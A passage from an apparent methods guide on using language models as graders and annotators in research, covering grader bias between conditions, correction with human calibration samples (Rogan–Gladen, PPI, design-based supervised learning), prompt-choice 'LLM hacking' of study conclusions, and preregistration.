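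The same design works for the questions that patients ask. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested five kinds of instruction, from prohibitive to permissive, with three wordings of each. In a bargaining task, the estimated effect of moving along this range was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 for the three wordings, so it did not depend much on any one of them. Crossing does not remove errors that all the prompts share, since a model that misreads double negatives will probably do so under every prompt.

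#### Paraphrase controls

Each positive and negative question would need a control paraphrase that keeps its framing. The paraphrase should change about as many words as the change in framing does. One that changes many more could make a real framing effect look like ordinary sensitivity to wording, and one that changes far fewer could make ordinary sensitivity look like a framing effect.

Someone also has to check that the paraphrases keep the meaning. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) used small substitutions as controls, including "stated" for "said" and "Tuesday" for "Monday". Changing the day changes a fact, though it should not alter how a model classifies a violent event. In a trial report, where timing and numbers matter, the same kind of substitution could change the correct answer.

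#### Hiding the condition from the grader

A grader that knows which condition an answer comes from may score it differently. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues about prestige shifted models' labels by 12 to 13 points. If such cues appear more often in one condition, they create differential error. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test for this in which the grader scores answers with no extra information, with a note that the answer is a revision, and with both that note and an earlier low score. Since the added information should not affect an answer's quality, any change in the average score is error.

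A team can run a similar check after it has finished grading. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) had the same graders score the same responses again after removing one kind of information from the prompt.

In the patient-question study, the grader apparently saw the answer and the grading question but not the patient's question, which hid the framing fairly well. However, the plain-language grading question revealed the language style. Answers can also reveal their condition by repeating the patient's words, as in "No, amantadine is not ineffective". Researchers could use software to remove such openings, but only if the rest of the answer still states the conclusion.

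#### Human labels in every condition

None of these measures guarantees equal error rates. In Fiedler's experiment, the grader favoured one model even though the grading prompt was identical. Researchers can only find out whether error rates differ by having people label a sample from each condition, without telling them which condition an answer belongs to or how the grader scored it.

The sample that people label should be random within each condition. Teams often choose difficult cases because they reveal more errors, but those cases don't represent the rest. In Crayton's study, the software's F1 score was 0.67 on a sample that favoured difficult responses and 0.92 on the balanced one. Where possible, people should also label the same items in both conditions, such as the answers to the technical and plain versions of one question. If the grader makes the same error on a trial in both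 conditions, that error cancels out of the difference.

A small labeled sample can reveal only large differences in grader error between conditions. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference of about 30 points between two false positive rates takes about 20 real negatives per condition, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 292. Skipping the labels also risks false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the rate of false positive results rose sharply when researchers ran ordinary significance tests on uncorrected grader scores from four real datasets. Researchers can also use human labels to correct the estimate, but this requires further assumptions.

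### When identical wording is unfair

Giving every condition the same prompt is meant to equalize error rates, but sometimes it makes them unequal. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that models may perform worse on some linguistic styles. Suppose the grading question asks about "xerostomia" and an answer says that the drug "won't help with a dry mouth". A capable grader will recognize that the two terms mean the same thing. But if an answer says only that "the medicine" probably doesn't help, the grader may not be sure that the medicine is amifostine, and may choose "uncertain". The same question would then produce more errors in the plain condition.

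Writing a separate question for each condition solves this problem but brings back the confound in the patient-question study. It is better to write one question containing both sets of terms, such as "Is the rate of xerostomia (dry mouth) higher, lower or the same with amifostine (the medicine in these trials) than with a placebo?" The grader then gets the same instructions for every answer and doesn't have to translate either style.

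Comparisons between languages raise the same difficulty. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examined tests that score a model by the probability it gives to one fixed phrasing of each answer. A phrasing that sounds natural in English may sound odd in Spanish, and the model then loses points for style. Scoring each answer by its most probable paraphrase narrowed the gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on a set of science questions. This result shows that using one fixed phrasing per answer had favoured one language, though the smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate, since models may really know less in Spanish.

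In other cases, the comparison is unfair however the grading prompt is worded, because the model's task differs between conditions. In one prompt, Crayton told the model to assume that an invented film existed. A model that then described the film was following instructions, but the same description after a neutral prompt would have been a false claim. Crayton excluded this prompt from conclusions about the effect of pressure, regardless of how accurately the software had scored the responses. The patient-question templates that ask whether studies show a treatment to be "good" or "harmful" have a milder form of this problem, so even a perfect grader could record a disagreement between two correct answers.

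## Correcting a grader's errors with a sample of human labels

Collecting more labels from a biased grader does not remove its bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five graders with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems where people clearly preferred one system. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably picked the same winner as people in 22 pairs. A Claude Opus model failed to do so in 8 pairs, even at the largest sample size tested, because its verdicts were almost evenly split or favoured the system people liked less.

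Researchers can use a calibration sample to correct for a grader's errors. People label a random sample of the graded items without seeing the grader's answers. Researchers then compare these labels with the grader's answers and use the errors they find to adjust the estimate for all the items.

### Two ways to adjust the estimate

In the earlier example of differential error, half of the answers to plain-language questions were positive, but the grader reported 47%. Suppose that the grader labelled 10,000 such answers and that people labelled a random 200 of them, with these invented results:

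| | People: positive | People: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: positive | 81 | 10 | 91 |
| Grader: negative | 15 | 94 | 109 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

In this sample, the grader's true positive rate, T, is 81/96, or 84.4%. Its false positive rate, F, is 10/104, or 9.6%. The first method rearranges the formula for the observed rate, pT + (1 − p)F, to find the true rate p:

p = (observed rate − F) / (T − F) = (0.470 − 0.096) / (0.844 − 0.096) = 0.50

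Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to graders, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in T, F and the observed rate.

The second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need the error rates. It takes the grader's average over all the items and adds the average gap between the human and grader labels in the sample. People marked 48.0% of the sample as positive and the grader marked 45.5%, so

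estimate = 0.470 + (0.480 − 0.455) = 0.495

PPI also works for ratings and other numerical scores.

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 48.0%. But the grader found fewer positives in the sample (45.5%) than among all the answers (47.0%), which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few. Both methods allow for this, and both fit the same formula:

estimate = human average in sample + λ × (grader's average over all items − grader's average in sample)

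In this example, the estimate is 0.480 + λ × 0.015. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. Fiedler shows algebraically that the Rogan–Gladen estimate corresponds to λ = 1 / (T − F). PPI++, a refinement of PPI, uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Here that λ is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 49.1%.

### Weak graders and small samples

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses those formulas to give the standard error, in percentage points, with a sample of 200 human labels. These figures are for the case where half the items are positive, the grader is equally accurate on positive and negative items, and there are so many graded items that they add no uncertainty.

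| Grader's accuracy | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 8.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 17.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points. In this example, the Rogan–Gladen method improves on that only if the grader is at least 85% accurate, and PPI does so only if the grader is at least 75% accurate. Quadrupling the number of human labels would halve every figure in the table.

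The Rogan–Gladen method loses the most precision with a weak grader because it divides by T − F. At 60% accuracy, T − F is only 0.2, so the division makes chance errors five times as large. PPI++ gives a weak grader little weight and relies mainly on the human labels, so it is never much less precise than those labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen method, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be.

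In practice, graders are often too inaccurate to help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat an estimate from the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

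*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a rule of thumb based on ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. A grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. Under the assumptions of the table, these thresholds correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%. The paper's accompanying software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

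### How many labels a 4-point difference needs

Suppose that the true rates in two conditions are 48% and 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs a standard error of about 4 / 2.8 = 1.43 points. With human labels alone, the number per condition is

2 × 0.25 / 0.0143² ≈ 2,450

where 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no label when about half the items are positive.

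A grader reduces this number. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the human labels, n, that a study needs when it would need n* without a grader and has N graded items:

n = N / (1 + (N / n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

As N grows, n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²), and further grading cannot take it lower. The table gives the approximate number of human labels per condition for the 4-point difference, with a separate calibration sample in each condition.

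| Grader's accuracy | 10,000 graded items per condition | Unlimited graded items |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 580 | 470 |
| 90% | 1,050 | 880 |
| 80% | 1,720 | 1,570 |
| 70% | 2,140 | 2,060 |

With a grader that is 90% accurate, a team would still need about 2,100 human labels across the two conditions. These figures assume the most precise correction. With the Rogan–Gladen method and a grader that is 80% accurate, the team would need about 4,360 human labels per condition even with unlimited graded items, far more than it would need without a grader.

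Kim's formula needs an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will be too small. In Kim's examples, labelling a larger share of the items that the grader handles badly reduced the number of human labels needed by at most 12.9%.

Labelling matched items, such as the answers to the technical and plain versions of the same questions, can save more human labels. If the part of the human labels that the grader fails to predict has a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions, only half as many labels are needed.

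The patient-question study by Yun and colleagues measured whether two answers agreed, so people would have to label both answers in each pair. Detecting the 4.2-point framing effect with human labels alone would take about 1,700 baseline pairs and 1,700 framed pairs, assuming separate random samples. That is about 6,800 answers, or about 4% of those the models wrote.

### Tests of corrected and uncorrected intervals

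The coverage of a confidence interval is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, so a 90% interval should have 90% coverage. Chen and colleagues measured coverage in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 1% to 10%. The graders were right 60% to 80% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw grader labels had very poor coverage, except when about half the items were positive and the false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals all had coverage close to 90% or higher.

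The team then used 1,401 human votes from Chatbot Arena on matchups between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders. The team split the votes at random 1,000 times, each time using a tenth for calibration and estimating Claude's win rate on the rest.

| Method | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not given |
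| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

For three of the six combinations of grader and opponent, the intervals from the raw labels never contained the true win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

The PPI++ intervals were valid, but the graders' labels did little to narrow them. Each comparison had 41 to 49 human labels for calibration. With that many human labels alone, the standard formula gives an interval 24 to 26 points wide. T − F was between 0.14 and 0.46 for these graders, so ρ² was at most about 0.2.

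The correction still matters when a grader agrees closely with people. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uncorrected tests on numerical scores were often most likely to give a false positive when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look statistically significant.

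### Correcting a regression

Social scientists often need a regression rather than just an average, for example to test whether the share of hostile posts depends on the author's party after allowing for age and education. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extended the correction to regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning. In one of the paper's simulations, a grader was 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on its raw labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

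The method first trains a statistical model on the labelled documents to predict the human label from the grader's label and other information about each document. To keep a document's own label from influencing its prediction, the researchers split the documents into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. They then calculate a corrected value for every document:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

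R is 1 if people labelled the document and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that the document was chosen for labelling. Suppose that people label 100 out of 10,000 posts at random, so π is 0.01. An unlabelled post with a predicted value of 0.8 keeps that value. If people labelled the post "not hostile", or 0, its corrected value is

0.8 + (0 − 0.8) / 0.01 = −79.2

This number makes no sense for one post, but each labelled post stands in for 100, and the large positive and negative corrections cancel the prediction errors on average. The final step is an ordinary regression on the corrected values. If its only term is the overall average and the prediction is the grader's label itself, the result is the PPI estimate.

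The researchers must know π for every document, and it must always be above zero. They can still sample some kinds of document more often than others if they record the probabilities. The method makes no assumption about the grader's errors, which may differ between conditions. It does assume that all the documents are available when the researchers draw the sample, and that the labels are the outcome of the regression rather than an explanatory variable.

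Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 collections of text, using 100 human labels to estimate how common each label was. The two collections below each contained 500 texts. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's accuracy | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Bias of raw labels | 9.0 | 34.8 |
| Coverage of 95% interval, raw labels | 0.6% | 0.0% |
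| Coverage of 95% interval, corrected | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Typical error, human labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias for both misinformation and toxicity. For misinformation, the grader improved precision about as much as 35 extra human labels would have, but for toxicity it hardly improved precision at all.

### Shared and separate calibration samples

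Using one calibration sample for both conditions would halve the labelling, but it can make a comparison worse. In the earlier example, the true rate was 50% in both conditions, and the grader reported 50% for technical questions and 47% for plain ones. Suppose that people label only technical answers, where T is 90% and F is 10%. The Rogan–Gladen method then gives the correct 50% for the technical condition, but for the plain condition it gives

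(0.47 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.4625

The correction widens the false gap from 3 points to 3.75. When both conditions share T and F, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by T − F, so the method magnifies a false gap more when the grader is weaker. PPI with a shared sample also fails to remove the false gap, because it adds the same amount to both conditions and leaves the difference between them at 3 points.

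Fiedler tested shared calibration in the comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, where the grader had scored the weaker model higher on biology questions. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The shared correction used labels for Qwen 2.5 only, while the separate corrections used labels for both models, twice as many in total.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
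| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In both subjects, the shared correction increased the error, and the wrong answer remained statistically significant. Separate PPI++ corrections using the same number of labels as the shared design gave +14.9 for biology and −0.9 for mathematics, with wider intervals. The advantage of separate calibration therefore did not depend on the extra labels.

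Checking first whether the grader's error rates differed would have given a warning in biology, where T − F was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero, so a researcher could have concluded that sharing was safe and then reported a false difference. When the true difference is close to zero, a gap in error rates that is too small to detect can still produce a misleading result.

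The biology estimate from PPI++ has the right sign but is about three times too large. Because T − F was close to zero for Gemma 3, the method gave almost no weight to the grader and based the estimate mostly on the correct answers in the calibration third of the questions. Gemma 3 must have done better, relative to Qwen 2.5, on those questions than on the rest. Fiedler used a single random split, so this may be due to chance, but it also shows that a correction helps little when the grader is barely better than guessing.

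Researchers who compare conditions should therefore draw a random calibration sample within each one. They can then correct each condition's result using the errors the grader made in that condition, without assuming that its errors are the same across conditions. Design-based supervised learning does the same in a single regression if the condition is an explanatory variable and people have labelled enough items in each condition.

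### What a calibration sample cannot correct

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items, of which two imperfect human coders labelled 10%. The true regression slope was 1. Correcting the grader with the coders' majority label underestimated the slope by at least 0.41, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. A second coder did not solve the problem because difficult items misled both.

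The same human errors shifted the estimated overall share of positive items by less than one percentage point from its true value. The coders' false positives and false negatives seem to have roughly cancelled out. In a comparison, these errors shrink the difference, as a grader's errors do. Human labels could therefore be good enough to estimate a rate but not to compare two conditions.

Chew and Williams propose that an expert review a random sample of the coders' labels, with a known probability of selecting each item. The expert can review disagreements more often but must also see some items on which the coders agreed, since both may be wrong. This design brought the coverage back to about 95%. Where the coders' labels were informative, combining them with the expert's labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. Any bias in the expert's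 judgement remains in the result.

A non-random sample causes a different problem, because the grader's errors in it may not match its errors elsewhere. The Rogan–Gladen method, unlike PPI, still works if the sample merely contains too many positives. Take a grader with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3. In a sample with 75% positives, its false positives and false negatives cancel, so PPI makes no correction. If only half of the new answers are positive, the grader marks 60% of them as positive. PPI leaves this estimate unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen method gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or the correct 50%. The Rogan–Gladen method works only if T and F are the same in the sample and in the new data, which is unlikely if the sample favours difficult cases.

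A random sample also stops being a fair test once a team has used it to improve the grading prompt, just as extraction prompts look too accurate on the papers used to tune them. The team then needs new human labels to correct the grader's errors.

A correction can also go out of date if a provider updates the grader halfway through a study, because the calibration sample was graded by the old version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that calibration between versions of a grader helped modestly for Qwen models but made predictions worse for Gemma models. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of items with human labels and grading it again at intervals. Since the items and their labels stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the grader.

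Such a set cannot detect a change in the material. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with people when it receives different kinds of items. A team that adds new trials or types of question therefore needs human labels for those too.

No amount of human labelling helps if the grading question is wrong. In the patient-question study, the grader judged answers about the safety of amantadine by what they implied about fatigue. If people judged the answers the same way, the calibration sample would show no need to correct the grader.

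## How often the choice of model and prompt changes a study's conclusion

A team without human labels cannot correct its grader, so its conclusion may depend on which model and prompt it chose. To measure how often that choice leads to a wrong conclusion, researchers in 2025 repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They used 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting 13 million labels. They call a wrong conclusion that arises this way "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended it.

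### How a conclusion counts as wrong

In one task, the models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use these labels to test whether Conservative and Labour manifestos contain different shares of right-wing sentences. The replication team ran each such test as a logistic regression,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx

where p is the probability that a sentence is right-wing, and x is 1 for a Conservative manifesto and 0 for a Labour one. They ran it once with human labels and once with a model's labels. They took the human result as the truth, counted a p-value below 0.05 as a difference, and defined four errors:

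- A false positive (Type I error) is a difference that appears only with the model's labels.
- A false negative (Type II) is a difference that appears only with the human labels.
- A wrong sign (Type S) means that both sets of labels show a difference, but in opposite directions.
- A wrong size (Type M) means that both show a difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

The headline figure combines the first three:

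risk = (false positive rate + false negative rate + wrong-sign rate) / 2

The false positive rate is calculated over the hypotheses with no real difference, and the other two rates over the hypotheses with a real difference. Dividing by 2 weights the two groups equally, so the result applies to a field in which half of all tested differences are real.

### Errors nobody intended

The table shows each model's average over all prompts. The last column is the average error in the size of correctly detected differences.

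| Source of labels | False positive | False negative | Wrong sign | Overall risk | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% | Not given |

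The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. A study that uses random labels misses nearly every real difference but seldom finds a false one, because the labeling errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels, which suggests that its error rates differed between the groups.

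High accuracy did not eliminate the risk. In one task, on essays by eleven-year-olds, some combinations of model and prompt had a risk of 50% despite an F1 score of 93%. The risk depended more on the task than on accuracy, and ranged from as low as 5% for recognising jokes to above 65% for some models judging factual claims or political ideology.

### What a researcher could choose to find

The team also counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gave a particular wrong answer. This count shows how often a dishonest researcher could get that answer by trying every combination and reporting only one.

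| Combinations available | Create a false difference | Hide a real one | Reverse a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.3% |
| Seven best models, any prompt | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
| Seven best models, same error with two prompts | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |

These figures are much higher than the accidental rates because the researcher gets many attempts. If each of five prompts had an independent 26% chance of producing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. The real chance is lower because prompts given to the same model tend to produce many of the same errors.

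The 94.4% comes from at least 90 combinations per task, many with weak models that a reviewer might question. The 69.7% for the seven best models is a better guide to what a researcher could get past a reviewer, but it still takes 35 or more combinations. Both require more than the "handful of prompt paraphrases" that, according to the paper's summary, can make virtually anything look significant.

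Honest researchers can benefit from the same freedom without noticing. A team might try a prompt, get a result that looks implausible, decide that the prompt was unclear and rewrite it, then stop if the next result looks sensible. Each step is reasonable, but the team checks its prompts only when it dislikes the results. Gelman and Loken (2013) described this problem in *The garden of forking paths*, long before language models. They argue that it can arise even when researchers run only one analysis, if different data would have led them to choose another. *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card's blog post about the replication, also treats it as an old problem in text analysis, perhaps made worse by a vast number of choices that researchers often don't report.

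### Why prompts seem to explain so little

The replication team fitted a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion, and it explained 15.4% of the variation. Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for only 0.1% of the explained variation, and how detailed the prompt was accounted for 0.01%. These small shares seem hard to reconcile with researchers' ability to reverse results by choosing a prompt.

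But the regression compared only broad types of prompt, not individual wordings. An average over many hypotheses can also hide large effects on each one, as in this invented example.

| Hypothesis | Conclusion with prompt A | Conclusion with prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right |

Suppose a study tests four hypotheses with two prompts, and each prompt gives the wrong conclusion about a different two. Both prompts are wrong half the time, so the choice between them explains none of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. But switching prompts changes all four conclusions, and a researcher who picks a prompt for each hypothesis after seeing the results can be wrong about every one.

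The regression also included accuracy as a separate predictor, which accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation. If a better prompt reduced the risk by making the labels more accurate, that reduction was attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt. Accuracy did depend on the prompt, and the best and worst prompts for a task differed in F1 by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Other studies also found that the effect of changing the prompt or model varies from case to case. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a prompt with restructured clauses gave results that differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of other phrasings with the same meaning. Swapping in synonyms moved the result by only 3 points, which could be chance. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and Schoonvelde (2026) tested four political science tasks and found that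 asking a model to adopt a persona or reason step by step sometimes made its labels worse. Larger models were not consistently better. A researcher therefore can't assume that a prompt will work well just because it did in someone else's study.

### Results close to the threshold

Whether the replication counts a conclusion as wrong depends on a sharp cutoff at p = 0.05. Suppose people label 500 sentences from each of two parties and find 180 right-wing sentences from the first party and 150 from the second. The p-value is 0.044, so the difference counts as statistically significant. If a model labels five of those 180 sentences differently, the p-value rises to 0.091 and the replication would record a false negative. Yet the model's labels match people's on 99.5% of the sentences, and its estimate of the gap is 5 percentage points instead of 6.

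Many of the recorded errors may be of this kind. The team tested directly whether the human and model estimates differed, and found a significant difference for 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions. Counting only those as errors would reduce GPT-4o's risk from 31% to very roughly 19%, which is probably too low because the test can miss real differences. The test also found a significant difference for 28% of GPT-4o's correct conclusions.

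In a second check, the team allowed for the possibility that the human results were false positives or negatives. They estimated the probability that each difference was real and used those probabilities to draw 1,000 sets of "true" answers. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by about 12 percentage points, because many barely significant human results were probably due to chance. Its rates of missed and reversed differences fell, and the overall risk stayed about the same.

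Errors were most common near the significance threshold of 0.05. False positives reached almost 70% when the p-value from human labels was close to it. Errors also peaked when the p-value from the model's labels was near 0.05, and that is the only p-value a researcher without human labels has. A p-value of 0.04 from a model's labels is therefore weak evidence. A much smaller p-value isn't a guarantee either, because error rates remained substantial far from the threshold.

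The 31% also depends on which hypotheses were tested. Just under half were based on information such as an author's gender or party. Software created the rest by splitting the texts by keyword, by length or at random. Random splits should produce few false positives, because a model's errors cannot depend on a group assigned by chance. Keyword splits may produce more, since a word such as "Trump" can itself influence the label. Because the 31% is an average over all these hypotheses, it does not mean that 31% of published findings based on model labels are wrong.

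### Whether the human labels are the truth

The replication team discarded texts on which human annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that approach in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and independently labelled the same texts themselves. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. In the other seven, agreement was 0.28 among the researchers and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and people.

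The models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, models matched one author's label 89% of the time when the other two authors agreed, but 66% when they did not. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the disputed texts. Some of the disagreement counted as model error in the replication may therefore come from ambiguity in the text or in the label's definition. For one study, a more detailed codebook raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached nearly the same level, though two small ones did worse.

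This seems to conflict with the replication, which found no significant link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But after the team removed the disputed texts, only five of the 37 tasks had a measured agreement below 1, and with so little variation, a link would have been very hard to detect.

Nakamura and colleagues have not shown that models can replace trained coders, because the three of them skipped the usual training and pilot coding. Agreement on individual texts also doesn't guarantee the same conclusion, as the example with five relabelled sentences shows. Nakamura and colleagues' results do suggest that, under the replication's strict standard, a model's answer is sometimes counted as an error when the question has no single right answer.

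### What the remedies achieved

The replication team tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. These combined three ways of choosing the texts for people to label, three ways of using the labels, and, where a method needed a model, three ways of selecting it. How the human labels were used made the biggest difference:

- Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available, and keeping the model's labels elsewhere, left false positives at 30% to 38%.
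- Statistical corrections, including the design-based supervised learning described earlier, greatly reduced false positives. One method brought them down to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But corrections raised false negatives by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.
- Using human labels alone, without a model, kept false positives about as low as the corrections did. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, the lowest average of any method.

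False negatives rise mostly because a correction widens the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty in the data. A study with 100 human labels can detect only large differences. The uncorrected mixture finds more real differences partly because it treats thousands of biased labels as correct. A low false positive rate is also a poor measure of success by itself. A method that always reported "no difference" would never produce a false positive, but it would miss every real difference, and the formula would give it a risk of 50%.

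It is more surprising that 1,000 human labels did better alone than with a correction, since in large samples a well-tuned correction should be at least about as precise as the labels alone. The correction software sometimes failed when labels were sparse, and the team had to try other settings, so part of the gap may come from applying these methods to small datasets. The result is a reason to report the estimate from human labels alone next to the corrected one, rather than to abandon corrections.

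Selecting the model that best matched the human labels reduced the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Having people label difficult texts instead of a random sample made little difference.

### Whether newer models remove the problem

All 18 models in the replication date from 2025 or earlier and are far less capable than current models, but capable models can still disagree in ways that affect a study's results. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the same instructions for rating how exposed work tasks are to AI. The models' average ratings differed by a factor of up to 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Estimates of economic effects based on these ratings varied 2.4-fold for individuals. At county level, the effect was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but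 not significant with another's.

The county results show that a paper using one model would have reported an effect and a paper using the other would not. This doesn't prove that the models support opposite conclusions, because an estimate that is not significant could have either sign. Yang and Wang argue that choosing a model means choosing a particular pattern of errors. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and their pattern is also different.

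### Fixing the choices in advance

The replication team recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, models, prompts, settings and statistical tests before the analysis. Preregistration works in most experiments because the data don't exist yet, but with an existing model, a researcher could privately try 50 prompts and then register the one that gives the desired result.

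To reduce p-hacking, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their prompts on current models, register the whole procedure, and run the final analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. The registration must give the exact prompt and settings, how unreadable answers will be handled, the formula for the outcome and the statistical test. It must also define a suitable model precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule. The team followed general-purpose models from four companies and found that the median wait for a new release was about ten days.

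The team tested the method on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which should be about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings, some deliberately leading, on 20 models. A combination counted as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as the lower-calorie one at least 53% of the time. The same combination failed on the next model for 73.9% of hacks on the first question and 72.7% on the second. In the team's preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed.

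The threshold for the food question, 53 out of 100, is low. Labels assigned by coin toss would reach it about 31% of the time, and a conventional significance test would require 59. Of the 184 usable results for this question, 24% reached 53 and only two reached 59. A combination that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination. Searching for a favourable prompt therefore gained almost nothing. The method is meant to have this effect, but most of the combinations that worked had probably done so by chance. On the review question, 26% of the combinations that had worked on one model worked on the next, compared with 12% of all combinations, so some of the bias persisted between models.

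Preregistration also can't correct an honest mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews from 2020 as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it read them in batches of ten. A team that had preregistered the batch method would have reported AI-written reviews from before such tools were widely available, and would have found the error only by checking against labels known to be correct.

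### Reporting every configuration

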